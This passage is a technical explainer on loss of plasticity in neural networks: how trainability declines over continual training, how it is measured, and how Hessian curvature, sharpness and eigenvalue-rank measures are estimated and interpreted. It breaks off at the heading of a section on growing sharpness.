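# Loss-landscape curvature as a cause of lost trainability in neural networks trained on changing objectives

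## How trained networks lose the ability to fit new targets

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a neural network's ability to fit new targets as it keeps training on changing tasks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers step by step to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the targets. A network that has already trained on a thousand tasks often learns the next one more slowly than a new network with random weights. After enough tasks, it may barely fit the new targets, while a freshly initialised copy of the same network fits them without trouble.

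Psychologists working with small networks reported the effect around the turn of the century, but machine-learning researchers began studying it seriously only in the 2020s. It matters when someone wants to update a model on new data instead of training another, and in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error and changes its own training data as it improves.

### The Continual ImageNet experiment

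Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature*. They paired the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make a sequence of two-way classification tasks, such as cats against houses and then stop signs against school buses. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images. They trained a convolutional network for 250 passes through the training images, tested it, and moved on to the next pair, keeping all its weights except those into the two output units, which they reset to zero. Later pairs are no harder than earlier ones, so a falling test score means that the network has become worse at learning.

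On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen substantially at every step size tested. Some did worse than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and others did only slightly better. These results are averages over 30 runs, and accuracy rose and then fell in the same way across many architectures and optimisers.

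In a second experiment, an 18-layer residual network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, five classes at a time, always with access to the images of all classes so far. At each stage the team also trained a new network from scratch on the same images. The older network was more accurate at first, but it lost this advantage after 40 classes and finished 5% less accurate than the new one. In a third experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk while the friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, and the standard learning algorithm did worse after each change. Performance also collapsed when friction was held constant. It rose for about 3 million steps, but after 20 million the robot failed in every episode.

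Dohare and colleagues draw a simple inference that frames most later work. Between the first task and the two-thousandth, the only thing about the learner that differs is its weights. Something about the random starting weights made learning easy, and training destroyed it. The damage is avoidable, since a penalty on large weights kept the ImageNet networks improving for at least 5,000 tasks. (Optimisers that carry a memory of past gradients complicate the inference a little, because that memory differs too.)

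In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) also found that reinforcement learning agents cycling through a series of Atari games lose the ability to learn good policies. Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) later observed the same failure on Continual ImageNet in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*.

The evidence from language models is newer and shows a milder effect. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting embeddings) on eight languages in rotation, 5 billion tokens at a time. After each rotation they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, a language outside the rotation, and recorded how fast its loss fell. Models of every size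 eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese, even though the researchers reset the optimiser before each task. However, they describe the effect as relatively small, and the larger models got better at learning Vietnamese for several rotations before they got worse. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) also reports only a limited loss of trainability when a language model is fine-tuned on a sequence of tasks, though its experiment was not designed to imitate long training.

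*Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) confirmed that networks lose the ability to fit new targets when tasks switch suddenly, and found the loss much smaller when one task blends slowly into the next. The phenomenon is real and widespread, but the largest reported losses come from small networks trained through thousands of sudden changes.

### Two neighbouring failures

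A network that loses plasticity becomes less able to learn new tasks. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, the better-known problem with sequential training, in which learning a new task makes a network worse at an old one. The CIFAR-100 experiment is designed to separate the two by continuing to train the network on its old classes, which keeps it from forgetting them.

Loss of generalisation after a warm start is harder to separate from loss of trainability, and much of the literature uses the word plasticity for both. A warm start means training from weights produced by an earlier run. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on part of a dataset, sometimes with wrong labels mixed in, and then on the complete and correct dataset. The warm-started networks could still fit the training images, reaching near-perfect accuracy as fresh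 networks did, but they scored lower on test images. Four methods designed to keep networks trainable made the training loss fall faster in these experiments but did not improve test accuracy.

The 88% and the later decline on ImageNet are test accuracy figures, so they do not separate lost ability to fit the training images from lost ability to generalize. A network that has fallen to the level of a linear model has very probably lost some of its ability to fit the training images, but test accuracy alone cannot show how much.

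Theories about curvature concern trainability, which is how well a network at its current parameters can reduce the loss on new targets within a fixed number of steps. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use "plasticity" and "trainability" interchangeably in this sense, and compare a network's trainability with that of a randomly initialised network. They add that the loss of trainability need not be permanent, since a network may enter a region of parameter space where learning is slow and later leave it.

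### Measuring trainability

The most explicit definition comes from Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*. Take the parameters θₜ that a network has reached after t steps of its main training. Draw a new loss function ℓ at random from some family, run a fixed optimisation procedure on it starting from θₜ, and call the resulting parameters θₜ′. Plasticity is then

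P(θₜ) = b − E[ℓ(θₜ′)],

where E is the average over the random draws and b is a baseline, the loss of some trivial predictor. For regression, b can be the variance of the targets, which is the loss from always guessing their mean. A higher P means a more adaptable network. The change over training is P(θₜ) − P(θ₀), in which b cancels, so the choice of baseline has no effect on whether a network counts as having lost plasticity.

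Each new fitting problem of this kind is a probe task. The experimenter trains a copy of the network on it, records the final loss, discards the copy and resumes the main training from the saved parameters. In the 2023 experiments, the researchers generated the probe targets by multiplying the output of a second, randomly initialised network by 100,000 and taking the sine, which gave essentially arbitrary values between −1 and 1. They then shifted these values by the trained network's current mean prediction, so that a network whose outputs had drifted away from zero would not be unfairly disadvantaged. The copy trained for 2,000 steps with the same optimiser as the main training, which is long enough for a fresh network to solve the task. The researchers repeated the measurement every 5,000 training steps with ten random target functions.

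In *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023) measure plasticity without a probe. They record the training error at the end of each task and count a rise in that error from task to task as lost plasticity. This takes less computation than a probe and tests the network on the tasks it is trained on, but it works only if all the tasks are equally hard. They use the error at the end of a task instead of the average over the task because every switch causes an unavoidable jump in error. A larger jump would raise the average and could be mistaken for lost plasticity, even if the network still ended each task with an error as low as before.

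Both measures depend on how many training steps are allowed. A network that needs 3,000 steps where a fresh one needs 1,000 fails under a limit of 2,000 and passes under a limit of 5,000. Neither measure alone distinguishes a slow network from a stuck one.

### The standard tests

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of artificial problems.

Random-label MNIST assigns a random label to each of 60,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The labels stay fixed within a task and are redrawn for the next. No pattern links image to label, so the network can only memorise the labels, and generalisation is not possible. Random-label CIFAR-10 does the same with small colour photographs, usually with convolutional networks.

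Permuted MNIST keeps the true labels but shuffles the pixels, using the same shuffle for every image in a task and a new one for each task. Every shuffle is equally hard for a freshly initialised network without convolutional layers, because nothing in its structure depends on which pixels are neighbours. There are about 10¹⁹³⁰ possible shuffles, so the supply of tasks is practically unlimited. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 of these tasks in sequence, showing each image once per task, and accuracy rose at first and then fell steadily.

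Continual ImageNet is the sequence of two-class problems described above. Lewandowski and colleagues use a version with 500 tasks in which no class appears twice.

In value learning, the targets change during training without anyone designing the change. Many reinforcement-learning agents train a network f to predict the total future reward of taking action a in state s. The true total is unknown, so the target is the reward just received plus a discounted prediction for the next state, r + γf(θ′, s′, a′), where γ is a discount factor below 1 and θ′ is usually an older copy of the network's parameters. Whenever θ′ updates, the targets change, even if the agent's behaviour and data stay the same. To study this in isolation, Lyle and colleagues in 2023 turned image classification into a small game. The agent sees an image from one of ten classes and earns a reward of 1 for naming the class,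 and the experimenters update θ′ every 1,000 steps.

### Slope, curvature and step size

If only the weights have changed, the explanation must lie in the shape of the loss around them. The loss L assigns a height to every setting of the parameters θ, and these heights form a surface called the loss landscape. The gradient g is the vector of first derivatives of L, one per parameter, and points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, replacing θ with θ − ηg, where η is the step size.

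The gradient gives the slope at a single point. How the slope changes along the way is a matter of second derivatives, and the second-order Taylor expansion combines the two. For a small parameter change δ,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. With d parameters, H is a symmetric d × d matrix, so it has d perpendicular eigenvectors. Each eigenvector v satisfies Hv = λv, where the eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along v. If λ is large and positive, the loss curves sharply upwards along v, as in a narrow valley. If λ is near zero, the slope hardly changes along v, and if λ is negative, the loss curves downwards.

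Researchers often use two summaries of the eigenvalues. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and the condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest, λ₁/λ_d. The condition number has a clear meaning only when all the eigenvalues are positive, which is rarely true in neural networks.

Why should either quantity affect learning? Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, set out the standard argument, which begins with a single parameter x and the loss ½ax² + bx + c, with a > 0. The second derivative is a, so a is the curvature. The minimum lies at m = −b/a. One step of gradient descent gives

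xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(axₜ + b).

Subtract m from both sides, use b = −am, and the distance from the minimum obeys

xₜ₊₁ − m = (1 − ηa)(xₜ − m), and so xₜ − m = (1 − ηa)ᵗ(x₀ − m).

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa, where η is the step size and a is the curvature. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires a < 2/η. If the curvature exceeds 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side, so x diverges. If the curvature is tiny, the factor is just under 1 and x approaches the minimum slowly, taking roughly 0.7/(ηa) steps to halve the distance.

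With many parameters and a quadratic loss, the same formula holds separately along each eigenvector, with the eigenvalue λ in place of a. Cohen and colleagues give an example with eigenvalues 20 and 1. At a step size of 0.09, the limit 2/η is about 22, and both directions converge. At 0.11, the limit is about 18, and the error in the sharper direction is multiplied by −1.2 at every step, which makes it some 9,000 times larger after 50 steps. If we add a third direction with eigenvalue 0.001, training for 2,000 steps at a step size of 0.09 removes only about a sixth of the error in that direction. A step size above 0.1 would make the sharpest direction diverge, so a large condition number makes learning slow.

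However, low curvature is not harmful in itself. A parameter error of size e along a direction with curvature λ adds only ½λe² to the loss, so an error along a flat direction adds little unless the new targets require the parameters to move far along it.

Real loss landscapes are not quadratic, and the 2/η limit is less strict for them than in the derivation. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on the full dataset, the sharpness typically rose to about 2/η and hovered there, while the loss kept falling unevenly instead of diverging. The Hessian depends on the data and targets as well as the parameters, so a task switch can change the curvature before any weight moves, and the curvature that matters for trainability is that of the new loss at the old weights.

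Both ends of the eigenvalue range thus offer a way for learning to fail, and researchers have put forward both, along with explanations that start elsewhere in the network. The open question is whether curvature causes the loss of trainability, passes on the effect of some other cause, or merely changes at the same time. Four accounts compete, though more than one could be true at once:

- Growing sharpness: training raises the largest eigenvalues until steps of ordinary size overshoot on new targets.
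- Vanishing curvature: most eigenvalues shrink towards zero, leaving few directions in which gradient descent can make useful progress.
- Saturated and inactive units: hidden units stop responding to their inputs or stop passing gradients back, and the network can no longer use them to learn.
- Exploding gradients, unstable optimisers and growing weights: a change of task sets off updates of the wrong size, or the weights grow until ordinary updates hardly alter what the network computes.

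## How curvature is measured and approximated

Two of the four accounts make claims about the eigenvalues of the Hessian, but for most networks that matrix is too large to compute. The network that Prakash and colleagues train on Permuted MNIST is small by current standards, with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, but it has about 2.8 million parameters. Its Hessian therefore has nearly 8 trillion entries, which would take up about 31 terabytes as 32-bit numbers. Finding all the eigenvalues takes time that grows with the cube of the number of parameters, and a study of lost trainability needs them at many task changes.

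Instead of computing the full Hessian, researchers measure one of its eigenvalues, a smoothed estimate of the distribution of all its eigenvalues, or the eigenvalues of a simpler matrix. These quantities can move in opposite directions in the same network, so a report that curvature "fell" means little unless it specifies which quantity was measured.

### Products with the Hessian

Multiplying the Hessian by a vector v is cheap, even when the matrix is far too large to store. Hv is the rate at which the gradient g changes as the parameters move in the direction v. It is also the gradient of a single number, gᵀv, if v stays constant:

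Hv = ∇(gᵀv).

Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, can also compute the Hessian-vector product Hv exactly. This takes a few times as much computation as one gradient and doesn't require forming the Hessian H.

Power iteration uses these products to find the direction of steepest curvature. It starts from a random vector v, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication scales the component along each eigenvector by its eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue comes to dominate and vᵀHv approaches that eigenvalue. Convergence is slower when the second-largest eigenvalue is close to the largest. If it is 90% of the largest, its component shrinks by a tenth per product relative to the leading one. After 100 products, the ratio between the two components is about 0.00003 of its starting value.

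*A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability* (Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt, 2025) uses power iteration to track sharpness through training. The main text describes one Hessian-vector product per training step, but the appendix gives about 100 iterations. One product from a random start gives a poor estimate, and its errors could be mistaken for real changes in sharpness. One product can be enough if each estimate starts from the vector that the previous one ended with. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which is the sharpness only if no negative eigenvalue is larger in magnitude. It gives no information about curvature in the thousands or millions of other directions.

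For those, Lyle and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues use stochastic Lanczos quadrature, which estimates how all the eigenvalues are distributed. The goal is a smoothed histogram, the spectral density, in which a narrow Gaussian bump of width σ replaces each of the P eigenvalues:

ψ(u) = (1/P) Σᵢ f(λᵢ; u, σ²),

where f is the height at u of a bump centred on λᵢ. The estimate takes three steps.

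1. Draw a random vector v whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1/P. Let f(H) be the matrix with the same eigenvectors as H and the eigenvalues f(λᵢ). The average of vᵀf(H)v over such random vectors equals ψ(u), so a few vectors can stand in for the sum over all the eigenvalues.
2. Run m steps of the Lanczos algorithm from v. Each step multiplies the latest vector by H and removes whatever overlaps with the earlier ones. In the resulting set of perpendicular vectors, H reduces to an m × m matrix with non-zero entries only on the diagonal and right beside it.
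3. Find the m eigenvalues ℓⱼ of this small matrix, and weight each by the squared first entry of its eigenvector, ωⱼ. The estimate of ψ(u) is Σⱼ ωⱼ f(ℓⱼ; u, σ²), averaged over the random vectors.

Researchers disagree about how much this method reveals. Lewandowski and colleagues reject it because, they argue, it estimates the largest and smallest eigenvalues efficiently but not the bulk in the middle, which can determine the rank. Prakash and colleagues call it efficient and accurate even for large networks, since the estimate converges exponentially fast. Both have a point, because the convergence result applies to the smoothed density and not to individual eigenvalues. The area under the density to the right of a threshold gives the share of eigenvalues above it, but the smoothing makes that share uncertain when many eigenvalues lie within about σ of the threshold. Most eigenvalues of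 a trained network are near zero, so if the threshold is also close to zero, smoothing can shift part of their density across it. The method can reliably show a broad bulk shrinking to a spike, but it is less reliable for distinguishing an eigenvalue of 0.001 from one of 0.00001.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix and the tangent kernel

Another approach is to simplify the Hessian itself. The parameters determine the network's outputs, and the outputs determine the loss, so differentiating the loss twice gives two terms. Take N examples and a network with O outputs. Let J, the Jacobian, be the NO × P matrix of first derivatives of every output on every example with respect to every parameter. Let C be the NO × NO matrix of second derivatives of the loss L with respect to the outputs. Then

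H = JᵀCJ + R, with R = Σₖ (∂L/∂zₖ) ∇²zₖ,

where zₖ runs over all NO outputs. The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It is the curvature that the loss would have if the outputs were linear functions of the parameters. The residual R comes from the curvature of the outputs themselves, weighted by how strongly the loss is pushing on each one.

For squared error, C is the identity matrix up to a constant. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, C has one block per example, equal to diag(p) − ppᵀ, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities. Neither matrix has negative eigenvalues, so the Gauss-Newton matrix has none either, and all negative curvature comes from R.

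Researchers commonly drop R, usually on the grounds that ∂L/∂z is small once a network fits its data. This justification is weakest at the start of a new task, when the network's errors are large and plasticity researchers most want to know the curvature. Prakash and colleagues derive an upper bound on the size of R on a new task. The bound grows with the curvature of the outputs, the loss gradients on the old task and the distance between the old and new inputs. By Weyl's inequality, each eigenvalue of H lies within ‖R‖ of the corresponding Gauss-Newton eigenvalue, so the two spectra nearly agree when R is small. However, the proof assumes that the inputs change between tasks while the targets stay fixed, so it does not cover random-label tasks.

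The Gauss-Newton matrix also connects curvature to the speed at which a network corrects its errors. Because C has no negative eigenvalues, it has a square root C^½. Write A = C^½J. Then

AᵀA = JᵀCJ, which is P × P, and AAᵀ = C^½JJᵀC^½, which is NO × NO.

Suppose v is an eigenvector of AᵀA with a non-zero eigenvalue λ, so that AᵀAv = λv. Multiplying both sides by A gives AAᵀ(Av) = λ(Av). The vector Av is not zero, because its squared length is λ‖v‖², so it is an eigenvector of AAᵀ with the same eigenvalue. Swapping A and Aᵀ in this argument proves the converse. The two matrices therefore share all their non-zero eigenvalues, and the larger one has extra zero eigenvalues.

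JJᵀ is the network's empirical tangent kernel. Each entry compares two outputs, possibly on different examples, and gives the inner product of their gradients, which indicates how much a training step that changes one will also change the other. For squared error, if J stays nearly constant during training, one step of gradient descent turns the vector of errors r into

r − ηJJᵀr = (I − ηJJᵀ)r.

An eigenvector of the kernel is a pattern of errors across the examples, and its eigenvalue determines how quickly training removes that pattern. A direction of low Gauss-Newton curvature in parameter space therefore corresponds to a pattern that training removes slowly. For cross-entropy, this holds approximately with the weighted kernel C^½JJᵀC^½.

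This equivalence also saves computation. Lewandowski and colleagues write that the C in the middle of JᵀCJ prevents them from replacing this large matrix with a smaller one. Prakash and colleagues show that using the square root of C makes the replacement possible. With 200 examples and 10 classes, the smaller matrix has 2,000 rows, regardless of the network's size.

### Counting directions of curvature

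Explanations based on vanishing curvature require a count of the directions in which the loss still curves. Matrix rank is of little use for this because almost no computed eigenvalue is exactly zero, so researchers have used three substitutes.

- The 99% rank, which Lewandowski and colleagues use, is the smallest number of eigenvalues that together make up more than 99% of the total, counting from the largest. They take absolute values, so negative curvature counts too.
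- The entropy rank treats each eigenvalue's share of the total, pᵢ = λᵢ/Σⱼλⱼ, as a probability and computes exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ). It equals n if n eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Bekal, Pujari and Kelly (2025), in *Continual Learning with Query-Only Attention*, apply it to the Hessian. As they write it, the formula fails for negative eigenvalues, which have no real logarithm, so it needs absolute values or the Gauss-Newton matrix.
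- The epsilon-rank, which Prakash and colleagues use, is the number of eigenvalues above a fixed threshold ε.

Researchers call both the 99% rank and the entropy rank "effective rank", though the two can give very different numbers. Both depend on each eigenvalue's share of the total, while the epsilon-rank depends on absolute size. For example, suppose a matrix has 1,000 eigenvalues: one of 100, fifty of 1 and 949 of 0.001. Their total is 150.949. The largest 50 add up to 149, or 98.7% of the total, and the 51st brings the share to 99.4%, so the 99% rank is 51. The table shows how each measure changes with the eigenvalues.

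| Eigenvalues | 99% rank | Entropy rank | Epsilon-rank at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100, fifty of 1, 949 of 0.001 | 51 | 7.5 | 51 |
| The same, with the largest raised to 10,000 | 1 | 1.05 | 51 |
| The original eigenvalues, all divided by 1,000 | 51 | 7.5 | 0 |

Raising only the largest eigenvalue to 10,000 cuts the 99% rank from 51 to 1 because that eigenvalue now makes up 99.5% of the total, although no direction has lost any curvature. Dividing every eigenvalue by 1,000 flattens the whole landscape but changes neither relative measure.

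A fall in a relative measure can still mean that learning has slowed. When the largest eigenvalue grows from 100 to 10,000, the largest stable step size for gradient descent falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. Cutting the step size a hundredfold to stay within this limit makes learning a hundred times slower along the fifty directions with curvature 1. The network has then lost useful directions because sharpness grew, not because curvature vanished. The 99% rank can fall in either case, so telling them apart requires the absolute eigenvalues.

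The epsilon-rank needs a threshold, and Prakash and colleagues derive one from the training budget. After K steps at step size η, the error along an eigenvector of the kernel has shrunk by the factor (1 − ηλ)ᴷ. Requiring this factor to be at most γ gives

λ ≥ (1 − γ^(1/K))/η ≈ −ln γ/(ηK).

At a step size of 0.01, for example, reducing an error to a tenth of its initial size within 2,000 steps requires an eigenvalue of at least 0.115. Doing so within 460 steps requires at least 0.5, the threshold in the table. Reducing the step size a hundredfold raises that threshold to 50, and the epsilon-rank in the second row of the table falls from 51 to 1. An epsilon-rank that accounts for the step size therefore reflects the harm that sharpness can do. For the full Hessian on Continual ImageNet, however, Prakash and colleagues use a fixed threshold of 0.03 and report the count as a share of all parameters.

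A rank counts curved directions but doesn't show whether they matter for the new task. A network with few curved directions can still learn quickly if the errors on the new task lie along them. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore also measure the overlap between the gradient and the strongly curved directions. They set the Hessian's eigenvalues beyond the 99% rank to zero and compute gᵀHg/(‖g‖‖Hg‖), the cosine of the angle between the gradient g and its product with the truncated Hessian H. The value is low if most of the gradient lies along the directions whose eigenvalues were set to zero.

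### The empirical Fisher matrix

To measure the rank at the start of many tasks, Lewandowski and colleagues needed something cheaper than the Hessian. They ruled out approximations that keep only the diagonal of the matrix, because these almost always have full rank, and approximations that assume a low rank, because these presuppose the answer. They settled on the empirical Fisher matrix. It takes the loss gradient gᵢ of each of M examples and sums the outer products:

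F = Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ = QQᵀ,

where the columns of Q are the gradients. F is as large as the Hessian, but the argument about AᵀA and AAᵀ applies again. The M × M matrix QᵀQ, which contains the inner products of the gradients, has the same non-zero eigenvalues. It is a Gram matrix, which simply means a table of inner products. Baveja and colleagues use 100 examples, so they need the eigenvalues of only a 100 × 100 matrix.

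A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, however many the Hessian has. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore divide each rank by its largest possible value and interpret only the changes. Lyle and colleagues (2023) use a similar matrix to look for interference between examples. They take 512 examples and scale every gradient to length 1, so each entry is the cosine of the angle between two gradients. A negative entry means a step that lowers the loss on one example raises it on another.

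In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Hennig and Balles (2019) object to treating F as curvature in optimisers that use it to rescale the gradient. In Lewandowski and colleagues' summary of the objection, F is not guaranteed to capture the curvature information in the Hessian.

The algebra shows where the two matrices part ways. Let eᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs on example i, and Jᵢ the rows of J for that example. Then gᵢ = Jᵢᵀeᵢ, and

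F = Σᵢ Jᵢᵀ(eᵢeᵢᵀ)Jᵢ, while the Gauss-Newton matrix is Σᵢ JᵢᵀCᵢJᵢ (up to a constant).

The empirical Fisher matrix replaces Cᵢ, the curvature of the loss, with eᵢeᵢᵀ, the squared error signal. For cross-entropy, the two are equal on average if the labels are sampled from the network's own predictions, and using such labels gives the true Fisher matrix. With the actual labels, they can differ greatly. For example, if a two-class classifier with one output gives probability 0.999 to the wrong class, the curvature of its loss is 0.999 × 0.001, or about 0.001, while its squared error signal is 0.999², or about 1, which is a thousand times larger.

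When a network has memorised one set of random labels and is then given another, it makes many confident mistakes of this kind, so the two matrices can differ most just after a task switch. The difference doesn't affect a relative rank if it scales every example equally, but it does if the network is right about some examples and wrong about others.

Lewandowski and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for using F. They write that a direction with no curvature is perpendicular to every example's gradient. This is true for the Gauss-Newton matrix with the usual losses, but not for the Hessian in general. For example, a loss that falls at a constant rate along a direction has no curvature in that direction but a non-zero gradient.

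Their empirical check is more persuasive. They used random projections to shrink MNIST images to 36 numbers and trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units, small enough to compute the exact Hessian. At the start of each new task, they compared the Hessian's normalised 99% rank with the ranks from the empirical Fisher, the true Fisher (with one random label per image) and the Gauss-Newton matrix. The empirical Fisher rank was very close to the Hessian's in the first few tasks, when the network lost its plasticity. Later it became less accurate but still followed the overall trend. With ReLU units, which output max(0, x), the match was good throughout. With leaky ReLU units, which let a small multiple of negative inputs through, it was good mainly while plasticity was falling.

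This supports using the empirical Fisher rank to find when curvature directions begin to disappear. It gives less support for using the approximation to compare networks that have already failed, or for relying on it in networks hundreds of times larger. Checking the 99% rank also doesn't show that the method can distinguish a shrinking bulk of eigenvalues from a growing top eigenvalue.

### Kronecker factoring

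Kronecker factoring approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix one layer at a time, and its main use in this literature is to connect curvature to a layer's activations. Let a be the vector of inputs to a layer on one example, and δ the vector of derivatives that backpropagation delivers to the layer's outputs. The layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix is an average of terms of the form

(aaᵀ) ⊗ (δδᵀ),

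where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. The approximation replaces the average of these products with the product of two averages, one of aaᵀ and one of δδᵀ. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has a trillion entries, and the two factors have 2 million between them.

The rank of a Kronecker product is the product of its factors' ranks. If a layer's inputs vary in only a few directions, the first factor has low rank, and so does the approximate curvature matrix. Prakash and colleagues use this to justify a training penalty that keeps the rank of the activations high. They use the factorization only for that argument and measure the spectrum with the Lanczos method.

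The approximation is exact when aaᵀ and δδᵀ are statistically independent, as they are in deep linear networks with squared error. In other networks, its rank can be wrong. Suppose half the examples have inputs along a₁ and derivatives along δ₁, and the other half have inputs along a₂ and derivatives along δ₂, where a₁ is perpendicular to a₂ and δ₁ to δ₂. The true block has rank 2, so the layer has two curved directions. The approximation has rank 4 because it also pairs a₁ with δ₂ and a₂ with δ₁, which never occur together in the data.

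Computing curvature layer by layer also discards all curvature between layers. In a ReLU network, the discarded curvature includes all of R. If the other layers stay fixed, the outputs are piecewise linear in any one layer's weights, so R is zero within each layer's block.

### Which loss and when

Every one of these methods also needs a choice of loss.

At the end of the old task, its loss is a poor indicator of trainability. A classifier that has memorised its labels predicts them with near certainty, which drives C = diag(p) − ppᵀ towards zero. The curvature and gradient then nearly vanish, whether or not the network could learn another task.

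Lewandowski and colleagues instead measure the Hessian of the new task's loss at the task's first step, leaving out the weight penalties they use in training. A penalty of q‖θ‖² adds 2q to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, which can push thousands of them above a threshold. This added curvature comes from the penalty pulling the weights towards zero, and it doesn't help the network fit the new targets.

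Prakash and colleagues measure the spectrum at the start and end of each task. The choice of tasks strongly affects these measurements. In the growing CIFAR-100 sequence, the network has already trained on 19 groups of classes when the 20th arrives, so the new loss is almost the same as the old one, and its curvature is low because the network already fits most of the data. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the epsilon-rank does not accurately measure spectral collapse on that benchmark.

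To compare gradient descent with random changes to the weights, Lyle and colleagues (2023) measure curvature on random targets instead of a real task. The two procedures produce networks with very different losses on the main objective, so comparing curvature on that loss would be uninformative. The targets are each network's current outputs plus random noise with variance 1, and the researchers compute the Hessian of the squared error towards them, so every network starts with errors of about the same size. Because the noise has mean zero, the residual R averages to zero over many draws, leaving the Gauss-Newton matrix for squared error. The result measures how readily a network can change its outputs in arbitrary directions.

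Measuring on random regression targets allows fair comparisons between networks, but it leaves out the effect of confident predictions on cross-entropy. This can hide a collapse. In a simplified network that Prakash and colleagues trained on Permuted MNIST, the epsilon-rank of the plain kernel JJᵀ stayed fairly flat, while the epsilon-rank of the weighted kernel fell along with accuracy. Measurements on random regression targets and on a new classification task may therefore disagree even when both are correct.

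### Sharpness under Adam

The limit of 2/η applies to plain gradient descent, but most of these experiments use Adam, an optimiser that gives each parameter its own step size. Adam divides each parameter's step by √v̂, where v̂ is a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. Parameters with small recent gradients therefore take relatively large steps. Let D be the diagonal matrix with entries 1/(√v̂ + ϵ), where ϵ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If we ignore momentum and keep D fixed, the distance from a quadratic minimum changes at each step by the matrix I − ηDH. The matrix DH has the same eigenvalues as D^½HD^½, so the stability condition becomes

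η × λ₁(D^½HD^½) < 2.

This largest eigenvalue is the sharpness adjusted for Adam, and it can differ greatly from ordinary sharpness. Suppose two parameters have curvatures 100 and 1, with √v̂ equal to 10 and 0.1. Adam's rescaling divides each curvature by √v̂, so both become 10 and the condition number falls from 100 to 1.

Baveja and colleagues use an approximation that takes less computation. They multiply the ordinary sharpness by a single average step size, which is η divided by the root mean square of √v̂ over all parameters. In the example, leaving out the common factor η, this gives 14 where the true value is 10. If the second parameter has had very small gradients, so that its √v̂ is 0.01, its adjusted curvature is 100, but the approximation still gives 14. Baveja and colleagues note that the error depends on how widely the entries of D vary, and that using a separate average for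 each layer reduces it.

The failure in the example matters for changing tasks. A network that fits its old task well has small gradients, so Adam takes large steps along directions that look flat in the ordinary Hessian. When the task changes, one of those directions can become unstable before the ordinary sharpness indicates a problem.

### Rescaled weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) raised the best-known objection to drawing conclusions from sharpness in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets*. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10 leaves every output unchanged, because max(0, 10x) = 10 max(0, x). But the Hessian changes, and a suitable choice of factor can make the sharpness arbitrarily large. The rescaled network makes the same predictions on new data as the original, so sharpness alone cannot explain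 why some networks generalise better than others.

Trainability at a fixed step size, however, can differ between networks that compute the same function, because their sharpness can differ. Suppose a network has two weights and outputs w₂ max(0, w₁x), its only training input is x = 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The network computes the same function with w₁ = w₂ = 1 as with w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1, and its output at x = 1 is 1. If the target is also 1, the sharpness is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair of weights and 100.01 for the second.

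The target then changes to 1.1, and both networks train by gradient descent with a step size of 0.1, for which the stability limit on curvature is 20. The first network reduces its error from 0.1 to about 0.009 in ten steps. The second overshoots further with each step, and its outputs after the first three are about 2, −7 and 69. The fourth step makes w₁ negative, so the hidden unit outputs zero and receives no gradient. The second network can no longer learn from this input, although both networks started as the same function and faced the same task.

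The objection is much weaker here. Generalisation depends only on the function a network computes, but gradient descent acts on the weights, so rescaling them changes how it behaves. Rescaling also affects Adam, but less. On its first step, Adam moves both weights by roughly η, which changes the output by about 2η in the first network and 10η in the second. This is a fivefold difference, compared with a fiftyfold difference in sharpness.

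The objection still partly holds when the step size can vary. At a step size of 0.01, the second network reaches the new target almost exactly in one step, while the first barely moves. Whether a sharpness of 100 helps or harms trainability therefore depends on the step size, and comparing the sharpness of networks trained at different step sizes can be misleading. The causes in this example are also hard to separate. The second network failed because its steps were too large for the curvature, but the curvature was high only because its weights were unbalanced, and the failure left a dead unit. Someone who examined the network afterwards could find evidence for three of the four accounts.

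## The case that growing sharpness is the cause

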